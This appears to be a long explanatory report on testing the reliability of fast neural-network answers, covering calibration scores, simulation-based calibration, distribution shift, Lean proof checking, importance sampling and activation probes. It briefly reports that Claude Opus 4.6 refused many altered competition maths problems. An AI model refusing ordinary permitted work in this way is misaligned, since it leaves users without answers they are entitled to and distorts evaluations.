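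The result is now mainly of historical interest. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, at increasing strengths. Distracting information still lowered accuracy, but accuracy collapsed only for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. The stronger models also stayed accurate under most changes of wording and format.

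Models still show weaknesses on harder problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) took problems from the AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, and altered the structure of their text in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for the thinking version of Qwen3-30B. All the models did fairly well with changes that only substituted words, so the failures may have more to do with reading an unfamiliar arrangement of text than with the mathematics.

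Closed models mostly held up in that test, but the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that altering olympiad problems can still lower the accuracy of leading models. The alterations include renamed variables, irrelevant details and harmless typos. The published drops in accuracy are selected examples, so they show that such failures occur, but not how common they are.

These tests don't separate fast answers from derivations, since many of the models write long chains of thought before they answer. Written steps evidently don't guarantee that a method will work on an unfamiliar version of a problem. A drop in accuracy can also have a cause unrelated to reasoning. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on the altered AIME problems mainly because it refused to answer many of them.

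## Testing a learned method over many cases

A claim that a network is 95% reliable is incomplete without specifying which cases the figure covers. The same network can be right nearly every time on one set of questions and do little better than guessing on another, and its answers may look equally confident on both.

### Reliable over which cases?

In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, roughly one that tends to produce true beliefs. This view, called process reliabilism, suits fast answers because it doesn't require the believer to see why the conclusion follows. A doctor's snap diagnosis can be justified if such diagnoses are usually correct.

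Laurence BonJour objected with the case of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power. One day Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. Many people think his belief isn't justified, even though the process that produced it is reliable. Whoever is right about this, someone deciding whether to use a network can do better than Norman by testing it first.

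Testing a method requires choosing what kind of cases to test it on, which raises what Earl Conee and Richard Feldman called the generality problem in a 1998 paper. Only a type of process has a success rate, and the single event that produces an answer belongs to many types, whose success rates can differ.

Suppose that a network reads 1,000 chest X-rays, with these (invented) results:

| Type of case | X-rays | Read correctly | Success rate |
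|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| No earlier lung surgery | 950 | 920 | 97% |
| Earlier lung surgery | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Earlier lung surgery, newer X-ray machine | 10 | 9 | 90% |

The next patient has had lung surgery and is X-rayed on the newer machine. Her result belongs to the types with success rates of 95%, 60% and 90%, and reliabilism has no rule for choosing which type determines whether the answer is justified. Narrowing the type further doesn't help, because the narrowest type contains only her X-ray and has a success rate of either 0% or 100%.

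Philosophers have proposed many solutions, and none is generally accepted. A tester has an easier problem, because the type only has to serve a decision. The user has to be able to recognise the group before seeing whether the answer is right, and the group has to contain enough cases. Nine correct readings out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 55% to nearly 100%, so the last row is too small to rely on. The 60% is rough too, but it is clearly below 95%, so a hospital would be wise to have a person read the X-rays of patients who have had surgery.

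The overall accuracy also depends on the mix of patients. At a clinic where half the patients have had lung surgery, the same network would be right about 78% of the time.

The generality problem also applies to derivations. "Multiplication on paper" and "multiplication on paper by a tired pupil" have different success rates, but a reader can check the written lines without deciding which rate applies.

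### Practice in a regular environment

Psychologists have asked a similar question about human experts. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied experienced firefighters who made good decisions without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those regularities. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts mostly don't, however experienced they are.

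Training gives a network far more practice than any person gets, with an error signal for every example. The quality of that feedback depends on the labels. For instance, Ruoss and colleagues' chess network couldn't learn to choose quicker checkmates because its labels didn't record how many moves a checkmate would take. The regularity of the environment depends on the task, and more training can't increase it. That may be why nearly every model on System1-Arena had difficulty with forecasting.

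A network can meet both conditions and still fail, as the clinic-trained mapping did in the general population. So a third condition is that the system is used in an environment with the same regularities as the one it learned in. This applies to people too. Kahneman and Klein warned that professionals often don't know where their expertise ends, and that a person's confidence in a judgment is a poor guide to its accuracy. If a network outputs probabilities, testers can measure how well those probabilities predict its accuracy.

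### Scoring stated probabilities

Testers commonly use two measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The expected calibration error sorts answers into groups by the system's confidence in the option it chose. In each group b, it compares the average confidence with the share of answers that were right, then averages the gaps, weighted by the size n_b of each group:

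ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |share right in b − average confidence in b|

Network A assesses ten patients, five of whom are ill. It gives five of them a 90% chance of illness, and four of those five are ill. It gives the other five a 20% chance, and one of them is ill. The network therefore predicts "ill" with 90% confidence in the first group and "healthy" with 80% confidence in the second, and it is right 80% of the time in both. The expected calibration error is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0 = 0.05. The squared differences between predicted probability and outcome add up to 0.85 in the first group and 0.80 in the second, so the Brier score is 1.65/10 = 0.165.

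Network B gives every patient a 50% chance of being ill. Half of them are ill, so its calibration error is zero, which is better than A's. But B is useless because it can't tell one patient from another. Its Brier score of 0.25 reflects this failure, because the Brier score rewards telling cases apart as well as penalising poor calibration. The calibration error measures only calibration.

The Brier score also gives a system no reason to misreport. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected penalty for stating p is

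q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. The last term remains even for a perfect forecaster, so a high Brier score can mean that the questions are unpredictable rather than that the system is bad. Comparisons between systems should use the same questions.

Neither measure avoids the generality problem. If the X-ray network gave every reading a confidence of 95%, its calibration error over all 1,000 patients would be zero. It would still be overconfident by 35 percentage points among patients who had had lung surgery, but nobody would see this unless they thought to calculate the error for that group separately.

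### Simulation-based calibration

Many scientific problems require a whole posterior over a quantity, such as the mass of a black hole, but no one knows the true value to compare it with. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) address this problem in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* by simulating cases in which the true value is known.

Suppose that a network estimates the share of a clinic's patients who have a disease from their test results. The check goes like this:

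1. Draw a true share from the prior, say 12%.
2. Simulate the test results of a clinic with that share.
3. Give the results to the network, and draw nine values from the posterior it outputs.
4. Count how many of the nine are below 12%. This count, from 0 to 9, is the rank of the true share.
5. Repeat the process many times and plot how often each rank occurs.

If the posteriors are correct, the true share and the nine draws all come from the same distribution given the test results, so the true share is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. In 1,000 repetitions, each rank should occur about 100 times, and chance alone would rarely push a count below 76 or above 125.

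The shape of the plot helps identify the error. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true share often lies above or below all nine draws, so ranks 0 and 9 are too common and the plot is U-shaped. If the posteriors are too wide, the plot has a hump in the middle. If the network tends to underestimate shares, high ranks are too common.

A flat plot doesn't show that the network uses the test results. A network could ignore them and always return the prior, which is like giving every patient a 50% chance. It would still pass, because the true share and the nine draws would all come from the prior, so the ranks would be uniform.

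*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) showed that simulation-based calibration can catch a network that ignores the test results and returns the prior, if the tester ranks a quantity that depends on the data as well as on the share. Statisticians had long thought the method could never do this. One useful quantity is the likelihood, which is how probable each share makes the simulated test results. The true share usually explains the results better than random draws from the prior do, so a network that returns the prior gets too many high ranks. For a correct posterior, the ranks stay uniform. The paper also proves that, with suitable quantities of this kind, the check can in principle detect any error in the posteriors.

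Even the improved check only averages over simulated cases, so it doesn't guarantee a good posterior for any single observation, as Talts and colleagues point out. It also can't detect a difference between the simulator and the real world. The mapping that outputs 91% after a positive result would pass if every simulated clinic had a base rate of 50%. The same simulator often supplies the training cases, in which case a mistake in it affects both the network and the test.

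### Regions that miss the truth

A related test measures coverage. A 90% credible region is a set of values to which the posterior assigns 90% probability. Over many simulated cases, these regions should contain the true value 90% of the time. If they contain it only 76% of the time, the network is overconfident.

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, measured coverage on seven problems, from a queue of customers to the masses of two colliding black holes. They compared amortised networks with methods that start again for each observation, using between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem, and running more simulations didn't always correct this. Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently raised coverage, but sometimes not enough to remove the overconfidence.

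Those networks are now several years old, so the results don't show how often current ones fail, but the case for testing coverage still holds. Hermans and colleagues argue that a region that is too small is worse than one that is too large, because it may lead scientists to rule out the true value. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) repeats the argument and links it to Karl Popper's view that science advances by disproving hypotheses. The balance can differ in other fields, such as medicine, where regions that are always too wide may lead to further tests for many healthy people. A network that returns the prior has perfect coverage, so tests should also measure how much a network's answers narrow the range of plausible values.

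Amortised networks give fast answers without steps to check, but their speed also means that testing them takes much less computing than testing the other methods in this study. Hermans and colleagues could check each network on at least 5,000 new cases without retraining it. The other methods had to start again for every case, so they checked those on only 300, and that still took about 14 times as much computing. The results for a network also apply to the exact network that people will use, whereas the results for the other methods apply only to the general procedure.

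A network can pass accuracy checks even when its uncertainty estimates are unreliable. Akbari (2026), in *Misspecification in amortized X-ray spectral inference*, trained networks to estimate the properties of X-ray sources from simulated telescope data. One network passed all the usual accuracy checks, and its estimates correlated well with the true values (0.84 on average). But its 50% regions contained the true value only 36% of the time, and its 90% regions 76% of the time. Training had stopped at a preset limit, and the network's posteriors had narrowed faster than they became accurate. Four retrained versions had much better coverage, but three still failed the rank test on at least one quantity. Because a network can pass one of these tests and fail another, it is worth running all of them.

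### When the world differs from the simulator

All these tests draw their cases from the simulator. When the simulator misrepresents the world, amortised inference carries a risk that slower methods don't. A Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler that works properly returns the posterior implied by the assumed model, even if that model is poor. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for amortised inference, explains that a network's output can also deviate from that posterior, in which case it may not be the correct conclusion from any set of assumptions.

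Akbari tested this by changing the simulated data in ways that the networks had not met in training. One change, a 3% error in the telescope's energy scale, shifted one of the estimates, but none of Akbari's checks on individual observations could tell the altered data from normal data better than chance. This is probably because other quantities in the model could absorb the change. The shift was small, at most about a tenth of the stated uncertainty, and a 3% error is at least ten times larger than is realistic for this telescope. Still, an error can bias every answer a network gives without showing up in such checks.

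Other changes do much less harm. In *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) trained two kinds of network to estimate the 20 coefficients of a linear equation from noisy data. The noise in training always followed a bell curve. They tested the networks on 600 new problems where the noise followed either a lopsided distribution or a mixture with two or three peaks. The table gives the squared error after 500 passes through the training data.

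| Noise in the test | Deep Sets | Set Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, as in training | 3.65 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided | 3.62 | 0.80 |
| Several peaks | 4.35 | 0.96 |

The lopsided noise made no real difference, and the noise with several peaks raised the error by less than a fifth. Shreshtth and colleagues describe this as robustness, which is fair for changes this mild. The lopsided noise had the same mean and variance as the noise in training. Least squares, the textbook method for such problems, would have the same expected error under both, so a network that had learned something similar would not be expected to fail. The coefficients always came from the same distribution, and changing that distribution would have been closer to moving from a clinic to the general population.

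The test also measured the error of a single best estimate, not coverage. A network's estimates could stay accurate while the probabilities around them became badly wrong.

Another of their experiments shows how a network can benefit from a regularity that may not last. The coefficients now came from a short list of possible sets, and each problem had only 10 to 30 data points for 20 unknowns. When the list had five sets, least squares had an error of about 146,000, against 0.35 for the Set Transformer. The network could learn which sets occur, while least squares treats each problem on its own. But the test problems came from the same process as the training problems, so the experiment didn't test how the network would handle a sixth set. Shreshtth and colleagues conclude that the errors of amortised methods under different kinds of shift remain "largely uncharacterized".

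Some methods are meant to reduce the problem during training. In *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, Kucharský, Mishra and Habermann (2025) added a training objective that requires a network's answers on real data to agree with Bayes' rule. This made the networks more robust when the likelihood was available, even if the statistical model was badly wrong. Roitman still lists calibration under distribution shift among the open problems for System-1 models.

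### Building a shifted test set

Testers can get shifted cases in several ways, and each supports a different conclusion. They can collect new cases from another place or time, such as X-rays from a second hospital. This gives a realistic success rate for that hospital, but if the rate falls, it may be hard to tell whether the patients, machines or labels caused the drop. They can also alter existing cases in one controlled way, for example by adding noise to an image or an irrelevant clause to a word problem. This shows what caused an error, but not how often such cases occur.

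A third way is to select cases that an existing system gets wrong. *Data for "Beyond Overconfidence"* (2025), a collection of outputs from image classifiers, includes results on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-V2 consists of new photographs collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure, while ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a standard classifier had misread. A low score on ImageNet-A shows that a weakness persists, but it isn't an estimate of how often a classifier fails on ordinary photographs.

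A set of altered cases should include some where the right answer changes, because a system that never changes its answer would get all the others right. Recording refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones also helps, as Claude Opus 4.6's refusals on altered competition problems showed.

If a system makes no errors in n independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). A system that makes no errors in 300 tests could therefore still have an error rate of about 1%, or 10,000 wrong answers in a million. This matters in practice because people use amortised methods on large numbers of cases. *Neural Methods for Amortised Parameter Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser) gives the example of a NASA satellite that takes about a million measurements of light a day, each of which needs its own estimate of carbon dioxide.

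Even a large test set can mislead if it is contaminated, meaning that test questions, or close copies of them, appear in the training data. Suppose that 30% of the questions were in a model's training data, and that the model reproduces the answers to all of those and gets 60% of the others right. Its score is 30% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%, which overstates its success on new questions by 12 points. The score is a correct average over the test set, but it includes recalled answers, and a user usually cares only about performance on new questions.

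Any benchmark that uses public sources, as System1-Arena does, is open to contamination, meaning that its questions may have appeared in the model's training data. To reduce this risk, testers can keep questions private, write them after the model's training has ended, or generate new ones with a program. Comparing a model's scores on original and altered questions can reveal contamination, but only if both versions are equally hard.

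### Questions with a known probability

Generated questions also let a tester check every answer separately, if the program that generates them sets the probability. With ordinary data, the tester sees only whether an event happened, and has to group many cases to judge whether a stated 70% was right.

*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) uses this idea in Sys1Cal-v1, a test for System-1 models. The company behind Jev promises calibrated probabilities, but according to Porcedda no public test supported the claim. The dataset has 92 problems whose correct probability follows from the information given. The easiest problems state the probability outright, and harder ones require counting, Bayes' rule or several updates in a row. Porcedda wrote most problems in more than one form, such as a table, a ratio or a sentence, which gives 365 questions in total.

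Jev can answer with a true-or-false judgment, a choice from a list of options, or a rating on a scale. Porcedda asked it each question ten times in each format, averaged the answers, and measured how far the average was from the correct probability. SemIf, an open model, offers only the choice format.

| Model and format | Average error | Average difference between equivalent forms |
|---|---|---|
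| Jev, true or false | 0.082 | 0.044 |
| Jev, ten-level scale | 0.114 | 0.066 |
| Jev, choice of "True" or "False" | 0.236 | 0.100 |
| SemIf, choice of "True" or "False" | 0.371 | 0.117 |

A user who asks Jev the same question in a different format can get a very different probability. The choice format tended to give "True" a very high probability whenever the correct figure was 50% or more. Porcedda suggests that Jev behaves as if it had a third option, "uncertain", which it drops before rescaling the other two to add up to 100%. A simpler possibility is that the figure reflects Jev's confidence in choosing the better of two answers, instead of the chance of the event. If an event has an 80% chance, "True" is clearly the better answer.

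The distortion is regular enough to correct, whatever its cause. Porcedda fitted a curve to correct the choice probabilities, which cut the average error from 0.236 to 0.120. The correction can reverse a decision. In one example, acting on a wrong answer carries a loss of 100 and passing the case to a person carries a loss of 45. Treating the statement as true gives the lowest expected loss at the original probability of 63%, but the corrected probability is 40%, which makes treating it as false the better choice.

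The gain may be smaller on new problems, since Porcedda appears to have fitted and tested the curve on the same problems. The paper's headline result, a rise in the median score from 0.771 to 0.978, also isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the second figure allows a range of probabilities as the answer, and a wider range is more likely to include the correct one. With a single corrected probability, the median is 0.903.

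Porcedda acknowledges that the questions are artificial and follow templates. These questions test whether a model can work out a probability from stated numbers, which is a different skill from judging whether a message is phishing. No one knows the true probability that a particular message is phishing, so testing that skill means going back to counting outcomes over many messages.

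## Checking and correcting a single fast answer

Success rates describe many answers, but for some questions a user can check a single answer directly. If a network is asked for two factors of 8,051 and outputs 83 and 97, the user can confirm the answer by multiplying them, without knowing how the network found them or how often it is right.

Checking is useful here because it is much easier than finding the factors. Someone who tried the primes in order would reach 83 on the 23rd attempt. Nobody knows a practical way to factor numbers with many hundreds of digits on an ordinary computer, but multiplying two candidate factors takes a fraction of a second. By contrast, the obvious way to check that 47 × 83 is 3,901 is to multiply again, which saves no work.

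A low success rate is tolerable when the check is exact, because wrong proposals only waste time. With an imperfect check, a low base rate of correct proposals can mean that many of the accepted ones are wrong, as in the disease test. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a report from Google DeepMind that only 6.5% of 200 candidate AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős were "meaningfully correct". If a reviewer accepted all 13 of those and mistakenly accepted 5% of the other 187, about 22 solutions would pass, and roughly nine of them would be wrong.

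### From a proposal to a formal proof

A computer can check a mathematical proof exactly if the proof is written in a formal language. Lean, a proof assistant, lets people write statements and proofs in such a language. Its kernel, a small core program, checks every step of a finished proof against fixed logical rules.

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that combines Lean with a network and a search modelled on AlphaZero. Suppose that the task is to prove that for every whole number n there is a larger prime:

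1. Lean displays the state of the proof, which consists of the facts established so far and the goals that remain.
2. The network reads this state, proposes several next steps, and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be. One proposal might be to let p be the smallest factor, apart from 1, of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n.
3. Lean tries each proposed step. If a step is valid, Lean displays the new state.
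4. The search continues from promising states until no goals remain. Here it has to establish that p is prime and that p is larger than n. (Every number from 2 to n divides n!, so it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided into n! + 1.)
5. The kernel checks the complete proof.

The clever step is using n! + 1, which the network can produce as a fast answer without justification. A bad idea wastes search time but can't make the kernel accept a false theorem unless the kernel has a bug.

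At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. A language model supplied hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. It then proved three of the five problems outside geometry, taking two to three days on each.

Checking during the search also helps newer models find proofs. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical statements written in Lean, reports results on a fixed sample of 100 statements. Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% of them in a single attempt and 68.0% when it could run Lean and revise its work. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 26.5% and 62.0%. The second condition also allowed the models more computation, so Lean's feedback may not account for the whole gain.

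### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but not that the statement means what someone intended. For example, (a − b) + b = a is true for integers but not for Lean's natural numbers. They have no negatives, so 3 − 5 gives 0 and the left side becomes 5 instead of 3. Such details can make the Lean version of a true claim unprovable, or the Lean version of a hard problem easy.

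*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) recounts a well-documented case. The problem is to find how large a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers and a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!. Without restrictions the question is trivial, because n can be 0, in which case the condition always holds and a + b − n has no upper limit. The website that collects Erdős's problems had stated the question vaguely, and it wasn't clear which restrictions he had in mind.

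On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof. GPT-5.2 Pro had written an informal argument, and Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, had turned it into Lean. The website's forum agreed that the proof settled only one version of the problem and called it a partial result. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version the forum had identified as intended. It said yes, and two days after the first announcement Aristotle produced a formal proof of that version too. Lean's kernel could not check which of the two statements was Erdős's question.

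Mistakes of this kind are common even in carefully reviewed collections. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 of them. An audit of the 100 statements in the sample found that at least 14 were unfaithful to their sources. Of those 14, seven differed slightly but were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. Only the last three could lead someone to accept a proof that doesn't establish the intended claim.

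One way to find bad statements is to have an automated prover try to prove and disprove them. AlphaProof regularly does this throughout the *Formal Conjectures* collection, and its successes mostly reveal errors in the statements. Another safeguard is to use a statement that someone else wrote before the proof existed, which makes it harder to adjust the statement to fit the proof. When OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, its Lean proof used the statement already in the collection, with only technical changes.

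*Turing Agent* (2026) describes a system that assigns the statement and the proof to separate agents. Before attempting a proof, the system compares the Lean statement and its definitions with the original text. This comparison is a learned judgment that no kernel checks, but there is much less to review than in a full proof. For example, the formal proof of one Erdős result in *LeanMarathon* runs to 8,513 lines, but a person who wants to know what it proves needs to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses.

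A formal proof can also depend on a result that nobody has proved in Lean. *Unit fractions with semiprime denominators* (2026) presents a proof, developed with AI help, in which Lean's kernel checked every step except an inequality due to Ramanujan, which the proof assumes.

A successful check also does not show that the argument leading to the proof was correct. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) reports that the mathematicians noticed a gap in ChatGPT's draft only after Aristotle had finished a formal proof. They translated the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty construction with one that worked.

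### Reweighting a fast answer

For a posterior, there is usually no simple test that accepts or rejects an answer. If someone can calculate P(x | h) · P(h) for any given hypothesis, though, importance weighting can correct the network's answer. A program draws hypotheses from the network's output q and gives each one the weight

w = P(x | h) · P(h) / q(h | x)

Hypotheses that the network overrates get small weights, and those it underrates get large ones.

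In the disease example, the clinic-trained mapping gives a 91% chance of illness (10/11 before rounding) where the correct figure is 9.2%. Suppose that a program draws 1,100 hypotheses from this answer, and that they come out in exactly those proportions:

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Network's probability, q | 10/11 | 1/11 |
| P(x given h) · P(h) | 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.0090 | 0.09 × 0.99 = 0.0891 |
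| Weight, w | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |
| Number of draws | 1,000 | 100 |
| Total weight | 9.9 | 98.01 |

The corrected probability of illness is 9.9 / (9.9 + 98.01), or 9.2%.

The weights also show how much correction the answer needed. If the network had been exactly right, they would all have been equal. The effective number of draws is

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w² = 107.91² / (1,000 × 0.0099² + 100 × 0.9801²) ≈ 121

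The sampling efficiency is this number divided by the actual number of draws, or 121/1,100 = 11%. At a clinic with a 50% base rate, both weights would be 0.495 and the efficiency would be 100%. A low efficiency therefore lets us detect the error in this one answer without knowing any patient's true diagnosis.

This method compares the network with a probability model, not with the world. If someone entered a base rate of 50% for the general population, the weights would again be equal, the efficiency would be 100%, and the answer would stay at 91%.

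The check has a more serious weakness when the network rules out a hypothesis. If the network gives "healthy" a probability of zero, every draw is "ill" and every weight is 0.009, so the efficiency is 100% and the "corrected" chance of illness is also 100%. A very small probability can have the same effect. If the network gives "healthy" a chance of 1 in 10,000, there is a 99% chance that 100 draws will all be "ill". The program will then probably report an efficiency of 100%, although the true figure is about 0.01%.

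The average weight sometimes reveals this, because it estimates P(x), the overall probability of the evidence. Here it should be 0.0981, and it is only 0.009 if "healthy" never appears. But in most real problems, nobody knows P(x) in advance.

### Colliding black holes

Gravitational-wave astronomers use this method to estimate the masses, spins, distance and other properties of merging black holes. In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) reweighted 100,000 draws per event from the posteriors produced by a network called DINGO. This took about ten hours per event with the more demanding of two signal models, and they estimate that standard samplers would take several months.

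For one event, they compared the results with a standard Markov chain Monte Carlo run, using a measure on which differences of up to 0.002 count as negligible. The largest discrepancy for any quantity was 0.053 before reweighting and 0.0022 after.

Over 42 events, the median efficiency was 10.9% with one signal model and 4.4% with the other. An efficiency of 11% was a bad sign in the disease example, but Dax and colleagues consider about 10% very good here. Their posteriors cover 15 quantities, and standard samplers are typically around a hundred times less efficient. The alarm threshold therefore has to be chosen for the problem.

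Much lower efficiencies did indicate suspicious data. The efficiency was about 0.001% on a burst of detector noise that contained no signal, and about 0.01% on data deliberately altered to mislead the network. Several real events with low efficiency had known problems with data quality. But a low efficiency doesn't identify the cause. For one event, the same data gave an efficiency of 15.2% with the first signal model and 0.2% with the second, so the data alone can't explain the lower figure.

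Dax and colleagues expect their network to avoid the blind spot because, like the networks trained on simulated patients, it incurs an unlimited penalty during training if it gives zero probability to the truth. This is a good reason to prefer that training objective, but the penalty applies to the training data, so the network may still miss part of the posterior for an unfamiliar signal. For one event, they also estimated P(x) starting from a standard sampler's draws instead of the network's. The two estimates agreed closely, although Dax and colleagues acknowledge that the test was not fully independent.

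The correction is practical only if the first answer is reasonably good. *Swift sky localization of gravitational waves using deep learning seeded importance sampling* (2021) found that some of its network's proposals were too crude for efficient reweighting. *Adapting to noise distribution shifts in flow-based gravitational-wave inference* (2022) used reweighted posteriors as the reference for judging networks trained on different samples of detector noise. *BilbyFlow* (2026) presents user-friendly software for estimating gravitational-wave posteriors with networks, which should make such checks relevant to more users.

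### When nothing can check the answer

Many questions have neither an exact checker nor a probability model that anyone can evaluate. A user can still ask related questions and see whether the answers are consistent. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

Only some related questions would expose the error. Restating a base rate of 1% as "1 in 100" would not expose the clinic-trained mapping, which ignores the base rate however it is worded. Asking for the chance that the patient is healthy would give 9%, which is consistent with 91%. A question about the whole population works better. Suppose that a system gives the 91% but also correctly states that 981 people in 10,000 would test positive. Together, these answers imply that about 893 of those who test positive are ill, when only 100 of those 10,000 people are.

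A consistent error can pass even this test. If the system treated half the population as ill throughout, it would estimate that 4,950 people in 10,000 test positive and that 4,500 of them (91%) are ill. These answers would be consistent with each other but wrong for this population.

Agreement among repeated answers has a similar weakness. If a model is wrong 30% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 11 attempts at a yes-or-no question is wrong only 8% of the time. If it is wrong on the same 30% of questions every time, the majority vote is still wrong 30% of the time. The results of He's test of counter-intuitive policy effects were close to the second case.

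Repeated sampling is almost pointless for a network that outputs probabilities in one forward pass. If the network gives an answer a probability of 91%, a hundred samples would only provide a rough estimate of that same figure. Checking the answer against a different model is more informative, but two models trained on the same text may have learned the same error.

### Confidence inside the network

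Researchers can also train a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its answer will be right. They often evaluate such probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, read a model's activations after it had processed a question but before it had written anything. A probe trained on trivia questions also predicted the model's success on other kinds of factual question, and was more accurate than the models' stated confidence. It did poorly on questions that required mathematical reasoning. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for code, compared with 0.657 when predicting from prompt length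 alone.

That comparison is important because a probe may only be recognising hard questions, which someone could do without access to the network's activations. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on answers in progress. Among responses that had not stated an answer after 48 tokens, a probe on the activations scored 0.758, while a simple classifier that used the visible text scored 0.641. But across different questions, the activations did not outperform every text-based method, and a fine-tuned language model did better with the text than the simple classifier.

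A little training data is sometimes enough to get a weak signal of whether an answer is correct. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) used only 50 general question-and-answer examples and reached an AUROC of 0.693. This means that if you pair a wrong answer with a correct one at random, the wrong answer scores higher almost a third of the time.

A probe is also a learned mapping, so it can fail in the same cases as the network it monitors. A probe trained at the clinics in the disease example would have had no base-rate errors in its training data, so it would not have learned to flag them in the general population. Likewise, if a model learned a falsehood in the same way as it learned many truths, its activations may look the same in both cases.

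### When to deliberate

A confidence signal is useful if it helps someone decide when a fast answer needs more work. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 100 and that deliberating costs 5, whether that means a written derivation, a slower sampler or a human expert. Suppose also that deliberation still gives a wrong answer 2% of the time. If the fast answer has a probability e of being wrong, the expected costs are

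accept the fast answer: 100 · e
deliberate: 5 + 100 × 0.02 = 7

Deliberation is worthwhile when the fast answer's error rate, e, is more than 7%. In general, the threshold is r + d/C, where r is the error rate after deliberation, d is the loss from deliberating and C is the loss from an error.

*What Am I Missing?* (2026) describes a system of this general kind that uses a probe's score to decide when a model should ask a teacher for help. The probe's Brier score ranged from 0.157 for the smallest model to 0.121 for a larger one. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how often the models were right. If a model is right 85% of the time, a probe that always outputs 85% would have a Brier score of 0.1275.

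The rule works only if e is a true probability, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that. If the network's estimate of e is 5% when the real chance of error is 20%, the user accepts an answer with an expected loss of 20 when the alternative has a loss of 7. If the estimate is 10% when the real chance is 1%, the user chooses the alternative and loses 7 instead of an expected 1.

This rule could fail badly with an overconfident model. Gemma-4-31B was at least 99.9% confident in most of its answers on System1-Arena, and under these costs the rule would accept all of those answers. Even if all its less confident answers were wrong, at least 15% of the accepted ones must also have been wrong, which is more than twice the threshold.

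Good calibration on average isn't enough either. Suppose a network assigns a 5% chance of error to each of 1,000 answers, but the true chance is 2% for 900 of them and 32% for the other 100, which averages exactly 5%. Under the rule, the user accepts every answer, for an expected loss of 5,000. If the user could recognise the 100 risky answers and deliberate only on those, the expected loss would be 2,500, with 1,800 from the 900 accepted answers and 700 from the other 100.

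The 2% also has to apply to the case at hand. Deliberation may fail on the same questions that a fast answer gets wrong, as happened when models reasoned from the same mistaken intuition about a policy. If the fast answer has a 20% chance of error and deliberation would reduce it only to 18%, deliberating adds a loss of 5 to avoid an expected loss of 2.

When a quick and exact check is available, it is often better to check the answer first and deliberate only if the check fails. If checking adds a loss of 1, the expected loss is 1 + 7e, where e is the chance of error. This is less than the 100e from accepting the answer unchecked when e is above about 1.1%, and less than the 7 from deliberating at once when e is below about 86%. For a factorisation, it therefore makes sense to check nearly every answer, however confident the network is.

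Without such a check, a user who deliberates only on doubtful answers will never find errors among the confident ones. Deliberating on a random 1% of the accepted answers would add only about 0.05 units of computation per accepted answer. If 15% of the accepted answers were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain about 15 errors, far more than expected from a reported error rate of 0.1%.
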